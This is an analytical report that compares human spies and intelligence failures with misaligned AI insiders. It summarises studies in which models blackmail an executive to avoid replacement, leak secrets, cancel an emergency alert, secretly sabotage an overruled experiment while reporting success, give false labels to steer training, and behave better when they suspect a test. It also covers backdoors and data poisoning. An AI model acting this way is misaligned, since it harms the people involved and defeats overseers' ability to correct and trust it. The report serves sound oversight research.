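In Sagan's simplest example, a second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but any engine may also explode or start a fire that destroys the others. Sagan supposes that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 (an invented rate), an aircraft with one engine crashes on 10 flights in 10,000. With two engines the figure falls to about 8, but with three it rises to about 12 and with four to about 16. Boeing used an analysis like this when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

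An extra safeguard can also threaten the thing it is meant to protect. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, headquarters could ask the crew whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both at once and might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

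The more guards a site employs, the more likely it is that one of them will help an attacker. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. They also describe the murder of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, in 1984. After threats against her, officials sent extra security staff to her residence to prepare for an attack from outside, but two of her own guards killed her. One had served her for years, and the other had only recently joined. An AI system that checks other people's work carries some of the same risk, because it needs access to whatever it checks.

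Sagan also argued that people work less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he had been e-mailing a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was following his messages, and neither was.

Backups can encourage people to take bigger risks, too. A joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket had two sealing rings, the second in case the first failed. In January 1986 managers at the company that made the booster wanted to postpone the launch because of unusual cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less flexible, and the shuttle exploded. Sagan thought faith in the backup explained the decision better than pressure to launch on time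 or NASA's habits of judging risk, which others have blamed.

Sagan did not show that sites should stop hiring guards, because his results depended on numbers nobody had measured, as Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In one of Sagan's models, every new guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead lowers it by 15 per cent of its current value, the collapse never happens. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that kept hiring guards without improving its ability to supervise them. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the level the managers wanted. But this result also depends on assumptions about how easily attackers could place their own people among the guards.

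A larger force can also protect itself better against a traitor. Bunn argued that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers might be disastrous, but one among 20 would probably make little difference. A site with enough people can also require two of them to be present for any dangerous task, as is routine with nuclear weapons, or three, as Russia's nuclear weapons guards do.

A rule that requires several people to act together works only if the same cause cannot compromise all of them. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to act together to open the vault. In 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million.

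## Where the comparison with a misaligned AI holds and where it breaks

A fault in one AI model can defeat several checks only if an organisation uses that model for several of them. No intelligence service has publicly described giving a single AI system all the work from sorting reports to briefing a minister, but the CIA is moving in that direction, and the companies that build AI have gone further.

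### How much already depends on AI

In 2025 the CIA had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said its planned AI co-workers would sort incoming material, flag trends and help with drafts, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The director, John Ratcliffe, said the CIA must not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

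In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making". An officer who lets an AI system choose which reports deserve attention delegates part of that work again, and the decision-makers may never know.

The American armed forces have moved quickly too. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, that AI models run on classified networks, and that staff can build agents to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. AI systems reportedly also help identify and rank targets in live operations. *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI in national security from the think tank CNAS, quotes a January 2026 strategy in which the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

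None of this amounts to reliance on one system. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and wanted several suppliers. He seems to have been worried about companies restricting how governments use their models. Having several suppliers also gives some protection against a hidden fault in one model, but this protection is limited because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

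AI companies depend more heavily on their own models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. The paper adds that many AI companies explicitly aim to automate AI research, including research on keeping models aligned. A misaligned model could then have many chances to tamper with its successor's training, unless safeguards stopped it.

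The same models also check work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that AI judges can determine which examples a company uses for training, which failures raise an alarm and which cases a person reviews. One family of models may therefore write a company's code, run its experiments and assess the results. Of today's organisations, AI companies probably come closest to depending on one insider for several functions.

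### The case for treating AI as an insider

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, thinks an AI system becomes a counterintelligence problem when it has trusted access and some discretion, can influence what the institution believes, and works in ways that are hard to inspect. A wrong answer or a software break-in alone would not make it one.

She uses Hanssen and Ames to argue that an insider who understands the checks can defeat them. She also cites the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but assumed that Egypt would wait until it had air superiority. An AI system that ranks and summarises reports could impose a similar assumption before an analyst reads them. Her "sharpest analogy" is Philby, because he worked close to the point where information becomes judgement.

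Montes, whom Graves does not discuss, fits that description better. She wrote assessments, as the CIA's AI co-workers will help to do, whereas Philby's influence came mainly from handling cases and running operations. Hanssen and Ames are also weaker examples of skilful evasion than Graves suggests. The FBI barely checked Hanssen, and Ames passed his polygraphs without special training. An AI system might also escape notice without being especially skilful if nobody followed up the warning signs.

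Pistillo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the risk from AI insiders is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. To illustrate authorised access and the harm it allows, they cite Hanssen, Montes, Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning, Harold Martin (a contractor who kept secret material at home) and Terry Childs (a network engineer who denied San Francisco control of parts of its own network). Most government rules on insiders refer to a "person", so they may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest in their memorandum that this gap could make AI the greater risk.

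The official concept of an insider covers accidental harm, so almost any AI system with access to secrets would qualify, but it would not necessarily behave like Hanssen. Childs may be a more useful precedent because he had technical control that his employer could not easily take back, and he caused trouble without a foreign power behind him.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply to AI ideas from personnel security, which protects organisations from their own staff. They draw on the general figure of an official who secretly serves a hostile state and on HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, but on no named historical spy. They define an insider as an entity that betrays trust, and compare people with AI systems on how deliberate the harm is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider turned, and how much access it has. They are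 cautious about attributing intention to AI, arguing that apparently calculated deceit may only be a model continuing patterns from its training data.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the human analogy "precise", on the grounds that the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organisation's goals. Philby, Ames, Hanssen and Montes do not fit this description, because each knowingly worked for someone else.

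The CIA officers who sent out the KGB's reports without a warning fit the comparison much better. They were loyal, but they had strong incentives to keep producing reports. CNAS describes a similar failure in a robot arm trained on human ratings. The researchers wanted it to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like success to the people watching. Loyal officers who pursued the wrong measure may be a better guide than the moles to how an AI system becomes misaligned, though the moles better illustrate the damage a trusted insider can do.

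### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence that AI models can act against the organisations using them comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent called Alex, which could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval.

In the main version, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the company was turning towards a "global perspective", and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system with opposite goals. They also showed that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but the researchers deliberately removed the alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind and that the board could not be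 reached.

| Threat of replacement? | Conflict over goals? | Harmful act available | Share of 100 runs per model in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmail | 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; 80% for GPT-4.1; 15% for GPT-4o; about 0 for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Yes | No | Blackmail | 86% for Claude Opus 4; 66% for DeepSeek-R1; about 0 for four models, including GPT-4.1 |
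| No | Yes | Leaking military blueprints to a rival company | From 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three models |
| No | No | Blackmail or leaking | None, apart from one leak by Llama 4 Maverick |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. The threat or the conflict must have triggered the blackmail, since opportunity alone was not enough. Direct instructions helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent, and forbidding it to disclose confidential information cut leaks from 96 to 75 per cent. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called highly improbable, seven of ten models usually cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

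The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on invented situations like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Training that explained why the harmful choice was wrong seems to have carried over better to such situations. The improvement is real, but a zero on a well-known test does not show how a model would behave in situations its developer did not anticipate.

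### Sabotage and false labels

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI agent on a fictional research project objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and its managers overruled it. In one run, the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then secretly altered the experiment to have no effect and reported that it had finished successfully. It admitted this only when a manager asked exactly what the experiment had used. Nobody at MI6 seems to have questioned Philby that precisely when he reported on the Volkov affair.

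Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once. The other ten models in the comparison never hid any interference in 200 runs, although several often interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to judge 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction to help either distress other AI models in an experiment or carry out mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the Claude model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers also told the judge that answering no would help train future models not to refuse.

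Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time when that answer would encourage refusals, but only 16.7 per cent of the time when it would discourage them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. The records and correct answers were the same in both conditions, so ordinary confusion cannot explain the difference. Some of the models' written reasoning included the explicit claim that the true label would teach future models the wrong lesson.

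Stricter wording reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, partly because the model often declined to answer. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, but the researchers had chosen subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong preferences, so the result does not show that the other models are better judges in general.

The results matter for any organisation that uses one AI system to check another. An AI judge that usually answers accurately could still give false answers on the few subjects where it prefers a particular outcome. A random sample of its answers might not reveal this, because most would concern other subjects.

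### What a staged test can establish

Tests like these can show that a model is capable of a harmful act, and control runs can show what provokes it, but neither can show how often it would happen in ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledges that real situations offer more choices and that its researchers put the important clues close together. A model might have used the affair simply because it seemed to be part of the story. Lynch and colleagues also searched for situations that produced failures and adjusted them to suit particular models, so the failure rates they report are a poor basis for ranking companies.

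Some evidence comes from outside staged dilemmas. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of the behaviour it had tested. Lynch and colleagues have since pointed to an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code, apparently to make him change his mind. CNAS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, in conversations representative of real use, sometimes invented facts and citations that its written reasoning contradicted. These cases are much less dramatic than blackmail but are better evidence of what happens in practice.

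Testing is also harder when models can recognise a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real or a test, the model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it classed as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classed as tests. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time in some evaluations, against less than 10 per cent for its predecessor.

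An investigator could therefore dismiss any good result by saying that the model knew someone was watching. The FBI reasoned this way about Brian Kelley, who looked guiltier to them because he reported the fake Russian who came to his door. Anthropic's researchers could check this suspicion in a way the FBI could not. They suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspecting a test and repeated the test. The model misbehaved more often, so their suspicion was justified in this case.

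### Motive and the missing handler

Graves observes that AI models do not betray people for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the traditional motives of spies. She is clearly right about money. An AI system has no bank account to examine, so a financial inquiry like the one that finally exposed Ames would find nothing. Hanssen said a serious financial disclosure form would have deterred him, and Ames said he might not have started if he had known a polygraph was coming. It is hard to see what would similarly deter a model.

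The judges that gave false labels are harder to reconcile with her point about ideology. They behaved like Montes, who spied because she objected to American policy. Martin and Mercer would warn against reading human convictions into this behaviour, but a false label causes an organisation the same problem whether or not the model really had any.

The AI's lack of a foreign handler is a bigger difference. Ames's betrayals did so much damage because the KGB acted on them and then covered its tracks. An AI that only slanted its summaries would have no intelligence service behind it. Its mistakes might all lean in one direction, but nobody would adjust the deception as the victims grew suspicious.

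Yet having handlers also put the moles at risk. Investigators caught Hanssen through a Russian file and Ames through payments whose dates matched his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, and Volkov, a would-be defector, nearly exposed Philby. If an AI system's unintended aim came from training, no defector could reveal it and no secret meetings would leave a trail. Such a system would probably do less damage than a mole with equal access, but counterintelligence officers could not use some of their best methods to find it.

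### Scale

Philby took years to move from Section IX to Istanbul to Washington, and he had to travel to Turkey to delay the Volkov case. Copies of one AI model could work in a dozen offices at once. Martin and Mercer add that organisations adopt AI largely because it can process huge amounts of information, so they tend to give it wide access.

A system that does more work also has more chances to be caught. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and an agency uses it for a million tasks a year, there will be about 100 incidents. If reviewers have a one in 50 chance of recognising each incident, independently of the others, they have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. A careful human spy might give them only two or three chances in a year.

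The calculation is much less comforting if the model misbehaves only in rare and important situations. It might handle 999,999 tasks properly and distort one assessment on the eve of a war. Reviewers might also fail to connect an odd summary in one office with an odd summary in another. The missing warnings in the Ames case went unnoticed for years partly because each reader saw only a few of the reports.

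### A suspect that investigators can copy

Counterintelligence officers could look at Ames's spending and record his pulse, but could not examine his thoughts. Graves thinks the comparison with AI "bends" here. Researchers can pause a model, copy it, study its training data and question the copies as often as they like.

They can also partly translate what happens inside it. A language model works with patterns of numbers that people cannot normally read, but Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn some of those patterns into ordinary sentences. According to Graves, these translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test more often than their written answers showed. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection, which someone who read only its answers might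 have missed.

The translation is incomplete and could be wrong, so investigators should probably treat it like a tip from a colleague, as a good reason to look further. The CIA and the FBI would have welcomed such a tip in 1986.

Investigators can't tell how the 1998 assessment of Cuba would have read without Montes, and this is the problem that copying an AI would help with most. If an AI system had drafted the assessment, investigators could give the same reports to a different model and compare the drafts, and do the same for a hundred other assessments. If the drafts consistently differed in one direction, at least one of the models was slanted. This would work only if the agency had kept the original reports and the exact version of the model, and it could miss a slant that both models shared.

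RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer, predicts that AI insiders "will be harder to find" than human ones because they can absorb more information and are better at spotting patterns. Their longer paper is more tentative, but adds that a model's training data may include every known insider case. The prediction would be persuasive if investigators had only the methods they used on Ames, but with access to the model itself, they may have the advantage.

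That access is not guaranteed. An agency usually gets its models from a company, which understands how they work but may not see the secret material they handle. Access also helps only if people use it. The FBI, for example, never checked its record of Hanssen's searches for his own name.

### Philby, a sleeper agent and Curveball

Writers who compare AI systems to insiders may have different dangers in mind. One is a model with an aim that nobody intended. Philby is the closest historical parallel because he was already a Soviet agent when MI6 hired him, just as a fault from training exists before an organisation starts to use the model. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned after joining, as Ames and Hanssen did. A model's behaviour might also change later, for instance because of new data or revised instructions.

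But Philby knew he was deceiving his colleagues, while a misaligned model may not be deceiving anyone. CNAS gives the example of a game-playing agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had passed every earlier test without hiding anything, because an agent that only aimed to go right would also have reached the coin.

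CNAS thinks intelligence and military work may be especially likely to expose such faults, because adversaries deliberately create unfamiliar situations. Military and intelligence users also want a model that will deceive outsiders but stay honest with its own side. Intelligence services have always asked this of their officers, and most manage it, but developers have little experience training models to do it.

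It is also unclear whether any current model has an aim as durable as Philby's loyalty to Moscow. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini had no memory of its earlier objections and had to reconstruct them from messages in its workspace, which a person could also have read.

A different danger is that an outsider secretly alters the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three degrees of this. An attacker might give the model a general political bias, which testers could detect fairly easily. He might install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or setting appears. Or he might create a "secret loyalty", where the model works out for itself how to serve him in whatever situation arises.

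Backdoors are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of very different sizes. According to CNAS, Anthropic's researchers have also built models with hidden triggers, and these models passed standard safety tests and kept the triggers through further safety training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the ability to scheme for an attacker. That judgment may already be out of date, because Gemini's sabotage required some of the same skills, although Gemini was not acting for anyone.

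An altered model does have a handler, so the attacker could learn what an agency believes and arrange false evidence to match, which is much of what made Ames so destructive. The attacker might first need a human spy, because most of the material companies use in the later stages of training is private and tampering with it usually requires someone inside the company. A mole there could compromise every organisation that uses the model without working for any of them. Banerjee and Aarne are also concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls. None of the historical cases involves a traitor at the very top of an organisation.

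Curveball corresponds to a model that produces plausible falsehoods. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", stating invented things with complete confidence. Graves treats this as a problem of accuracy, not counterintelligence, and Curveball likewise was not a mole. The distinction is sensible, but the damage can be just as great, because language models are very good at producing the kind of technical detail that made analysts believe Curveball. Martin and Mercer worry most about a model that is nearly always right, because its users will have stopped checking by the time it makes a serious mistake.

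Unlike Curveball, a model has no asylum claim to protect. An analyst can also ask it for its sources at any time, whereas the Germans did not give the Americans that access to Curveball. The analyst still has to look the sources up, because the model may have invented them too.

AI could also help fabricators like Curveball invent more convincing stories. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a former CIA officer, warns that a source could give a model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his ministry and his own past reports, and get a convincing story to sell. He could add false photographs and documents, which until recently would have required an intelligence service's help. If the agency then used AI to judge whether the story was plausible, the fabricator could have run the same test first.

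### The officers who were loyal

Philby, Ames, Hanssen and Montes are famous because they did so much harm. Many other people held similar posts without betraying anyone, and a list of disasters leaves them out, so it can't be used to calculate how often trusted insiders betray their services. It also leaves out whatever those services gained by trusting the loyal insiders. Anthropic says that human insider threats are rare, and that the same is currently true of AI.

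The objection is valid for claims about frequency, so the betrayals by these four people can't show that AI systems are likely to betray their users. But this report uses the cases to examine how one person's position could weaken several checks at once. The objection has less force against that use, because one well-documented example is enough to show that this can happen. The cases also give some idea of the possible damage, provided that readers remember they are among the worst and not typical.

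Known cases may also mislead in the opposite direction, because they include only the spies who were caught. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as evidence that there is none. This is a good reason to be cautious about low figures, but it cannot justify a high one. WINPAC's analysts made that kind of error when they treated the failure to find Iraq's mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

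The objection applies to the AI tests as well, since researchers publish the simulations in which models behave badly. Better evidence is possible for AI, though. Nobody can rerun an officer's career to see how often he would turn traitor, but an agency could carefully check a random sample of its AI systems' ordinary work against the original reports and count the failures.

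## What the services changed, what suspicion cost, and which remedies carry over to AI

American officials changed the rules after Ames, after Hanssen and after the Iraq estimate. Most of the changes were meant to make someone else examine a judgement that one person or office had previously made alone.

### After Ames

Deutch announced his reforms on 31 October 1995. So that warnings would not be left out again, he set up a separate review of the Directorate of Operations' most sensitive human reporting, to be run by the National Intelligence Council. He said the directorate and its readers both accepted this as a way to inform readers "without excessive intrusion into operations".

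He also changed asset validation by involving analysts and counterintelligence officers from the start of a case. Other reforms had begun before he took office, including the creation of a National Counterintelligence Center at the CIA, headed by a senior FBI officer.

The separate review and the team approach were sensible fixes, because the officers who gained most from a source had also been describing him to everyone else. But a team can still misjudge a source if its evidence is poor. The CIA's meeting about Curveball in December 2002 brought operations officers and analysts together, much as Deutch had wanted. The analyst's confidence prevailed, although it rested mainly on Curveball's own reports.

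The reforms also did little for other agencies. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs observed in 2002 that one agency after another had rebuilt its security only after finding a spy of its own. It wanted a system in which a lapse at one agency would lead to changes at all of them.

### The FBI's 21 recommendations

In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general made 21 recommendations to the FBI about the faults that had protected Hanssen. The inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant progress on most of them, but the FBI had still not fully carried out some of the most important.

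| Recommendation | Fault in the Hanssen case | Position in September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that does nothing but look for spies inside the FBI | The FBI would not suspect its own staff | Unit created in 2002 with other duties as well; the FBI had only recently agreed to remove them |
| A senior officer from the CIA or another agency in the section that investigates espionage | Investigators kept returning to a CIA suspect | The FBI had asked for one and the CIA had agreed verbally |
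| One central store of damaging information about employees | Warnings about Hanssen never came together | Not fully working; the FBI aimed to finish the supporting computer system by 2012 |
| Yearly financial disclosure | Nobody examined his bank accounts | About 10,000 employees filing in 2006, with 19,000 planned by 2008 |
| Random polygraphs | He never took one | People liable to testing rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005 |
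| Monitoring of computer use | He searched for his own name undetected | Considerable progress, but one instructor to teach the case system to all new agents and analysts |

The FBI told CBS News that it agreed with all the recommendations, but it had resisted the first one for several years, and it declined to adopt the CIA's system for protecting information about its most sensitive sources.

The FBI weakened one safeguard in March 2005, when it stopped interviewing references and neighbours as part of reinvestigating employees, unless something else had raised a concern. The government's standards no longer required these interviews, and the FBI had a backlog. Its security officers still interviewed the employee, but they prepared by reading only a questionnaire the employee had filled in.

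By then the FBI also had a new spy, Leandro Aragoncillo, who joined as an intelligence analyst in July 2004 after working in the vice president's office. He passed secrets to current and former Philippine officials. His credit report showed heavy debts and a large recent repayment, but reviewers noted "no pertinent information". He also passed a polygraph. The FBI had ruled him ineligible for the most restricted intelligence because two of his siblings were not American citizens, but he then stated on a form that he had no such relatives and received the access.

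In November 2004 a colleague of Aragoncillo's saw on his screen the results of a search for "Philippines" and "corruption", which had nothing to do with their group's work. She reported it that day, partly because the Hanssen case had made people more careful. The security officer doubted that a spy would run such a search on a screen anyone could see. He also thought Aragoncillo would have had better access at the White House. He did not check the record of Aragoncillo's searches.

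The following March, immigration officials asked about Aragoncillo's part in an associate's case. The same security officer helped write up their inquiry but did not connect it with the November warning until June, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The case moved quickly once the FBI audited the searches in July, and agents arrested Aragoncillo in September.

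He lasted 14 months at the FBI, compared with more than two decades for Hanssen. This is some evidence of improvement, though the FBI might not have found him without another agency's inquiry. The new training had worked on the colleague who reported him, and the search records were available. The weak point was one man, who decided the warning was too implausible to need checking.

### Describing sources and withdrawing reports

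Before the Iraq war, officials examining claims about Iraqi weapons generally did not know that many came from defectors linked to exile groups that wanted an invasion. Jehl (2004), in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*, reported that the CIA was changing its practice. A broader rule followed in October 2007. Its central requirement was "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting behind an analytic judgement (Federation of American Scientists, *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*).

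emptywheel's *The IC's New Sourcing Rules* (2007), a blog post, quotes a Washington Post report that credited stricter sourcing with helping to change the conclusions of a new estimate, on Iran's nuclear programme. Agencies had to consult more sources and admit more openly what they did not know. New evidence may have mattered as much as the new rules.

The WMD Commission thought that a uniform duty to correct or recall bad reports could have kept the Iraqi major's claims out of the 2002 estimate. ODNI's *ICPM 2020-200-01* (2020), which replaced earlier instructions, requires every agency to use the same five terms in these notices, including "substantive revision" and "substantive recall". Shared terms should make a notice harder to misunderstand, but they cannot make managers issue one. The agencies did not recall Curveball's reports until about seven months after analysts in Iraq had concluded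 that he was lying.

### James Angleton and the defectors

All these reforms asked officials to be more suspicious. The CIA had already learned what happens when suspicion has no limits.

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974. He had been close to Philby, who met him at least 22 times on visits to the CIA between 1949 and 1951. In *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, an internal CIA study, Royden (2011) writes that Philby's exposure almost certainly made Angleton more willing to believe there were moles at the CIA. Angleton also admired Britain's wartime control of German agents, and he came to believe that the KGB was deceiving the West in the same way on a far larger scale.

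Angleton found an ally in Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961. At first Golitsyn knew of one spy connected with the CIA, codenamed Sasha. By October 1964 he was accusing five CIA employees and suggesting there might be 30 moles. Angleton had arranged for him to see the agency's personnel files. Royden found that, apart from Sasha, all of Golitsyn's suspects came from those files and his theories about KGB methods, but the CIA treated his conclusions as if they were secrets from Moscow.

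Sasha turned out to be Igor Orlov, who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. Before investigators established this, suspicion had fallen on Serge Karlow, an officer whose original surname seemed to fit Golitsyn's description. The FBI concluded that Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. The career of another officer, Richard Kovich, stalled although nobody ever produced evidence against him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

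Yuri Nosenko suffered more. A KGB officer, he approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, who had once lived in the Soviet Union. He also said the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Angleton and Golitsyn believed the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive the Americans.

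Before the CIA gave Nosenko a polygraph that April, someone told the examiner that Nosenko was a fake and that the aim was to break his story. The agency then kept him in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years. Angleton was not solely responsible, because the Soviet division was formally in charge of Nosenko and the CIA's leaders approved his confinement. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security and the FBI separately concluded that he was genuine. He had lied about his rank and some other minor matters, but other apparent lies were the result of bad translation. He had also supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers.

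The damage to CIA operations against the Soviet Union is harder to measure. In a December 1976 CIA study, John Hart, a former senior operations officer, describes how Nosenko suggested recruiting two Soviet officials he knew, one in New York and one in Paris. The agency had independent evidence that both might be willing. Officers in the Soviet division took this as a sign that the KGB was offering the men as bait.

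Hart concluded that such reasoning "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". Analysts who trusted Curveball had mistaken one man's story for several independent reports. Angleton's followers made the reverse mistake, assuming that Moscow had coordinated reports that were in fact independent. In both cases, analysts could no longer use agreement between sources to find out what was true.

### The case for Angleton

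*Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) includes a speech Tennent Bagley gave at a 2012 conference in defence of Angleton. Bagley had handled Nosenko and later ran counterintelligence in the Soviet division. He denied that Angleton had paralysed Soviet operations, treated every source as controlled or turned away a single defector. He said that each mole hunt had begun with a specific lead. He also said that at least two moles had been inside the CIA in Angleton's time, and that one had exposed 12 people secretly helping the agency.

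He also blamed Angleton's critics for two later CIA failures. By his account, they made suspicion so unfashionable that officers sneered at it as "sick-think". The CIA's sources in Cuba then turned out to be under Cuban control, and in the mid-1980s the Soviets arrested the agency's sources inside their intelligence services.

Bagley had his own decisions to defend, but some of this is persuasive. Deutch also found that the CIA had neglected counterintelligence by the time of the Ames case. "Paralysed" is probably too strong for the earlier period, since Hart reports that the Soviet division's chief kept pushing for new cases and that officers occasionally tried to recruit Nosenko's two friends. Hart had no time to study most of the files, and he admitted that nobody knows how many agents the CIA lost because of its suspicions.

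The existence of real moles is a weaker defence of Angleton. It shows that he was reasonable to look for them, but not that he looked in the right places. Every name Golitsyn supplied except Orlov's led nowhere. Angleton also doubted Dmitri Polyakov, codenamed Top Hat, who became one of the CIA's most productive Soviet sources. Hanssen and Ames later betrayed Polyakov, and the Soviets executed him.

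Few people could correct Angleton. His staff could read the Soviet division's operational files, but the division could not see his. According to Hart, Angleton preferred talking to writing, and his staff never set out the supposed Soviet plot in a complete document that others could test. Royden concludes that no counterintelligence officer should have unfettered authority. Angleton was loyal, but much of the CIA's work against the Soviet Union depended on his judgement and suffered when he was wrong.

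### Which remedies fit an AI system

**Separating roles** carries over only if the agency separates the models as well as the jobs. Since October 2003 the FBI has barred employees from investigations in which they are suspects. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a model from reviewing an assessment it had drafted or helping to investigate its own errors. The rule would have to cover every copy of the model, whatever each office called it.

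The FBI struggled to decide who else to exclude. Its first rule covered anyone with "an interest in the outcome". The inspector general thought this too vague, and the FBI then specified a close personal relationship with the suspect. An agency would face a similar question about two models from one developer, or a model trained partly on another's answers. The agency would be prudent to treat such models as related until tests on its own work showed otherwise.

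Keeping **an independent source of evidence** matters even more. A second model given only the first one's summary has the same problem as a minister reading a briefing, because the facts have already been selected. It should get the original reports, and some human analysts should regularly write assessments from those reports without seeing the AI's version. This remedy carries over well, but it takes skilled people, and an agency that lets AI do all the first reading may eventually have few left.

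**Labelling** has already begun. In December 2024 the American agencies revised their standard for citing openly available and commercial information. The revised standard covers AI-backed services, according to ExecutiveGov, and tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*. Graves wants agencies to also track which datasets each AI agent has used and which products it has influenced.

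If every report eventually carries the label "AI-assisted", readers will ignore it. A useful record would identify the model and version, list the reports the model received and those it left out, and show whether it selected evidence, summarised it or drafted the judgement. Most readers need only a line of this, but the agency should keep the full record. It should also make the line hard to remove, because Air Force officials once cut a CIA warning out of a summary.

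**Periodic rechecking** should be easier for models than for people. Graves compares it with reinvestigating officers who hold security clearances, and would recheck a model when its training changes or developers discover a new kind of failure. The FBI dropped interviews because it had too many employees to investigate, but an agency could give a model a thousand old assignments overnight. The assignments should come from real work, since models can sometimes recognise an artificial test. If someone later makes a specific complaint about a model that did well, the agency should still investigate. CIA investigators made the mistake of putting aside questions about Ames's unexplained money after he passed his second polygraph.

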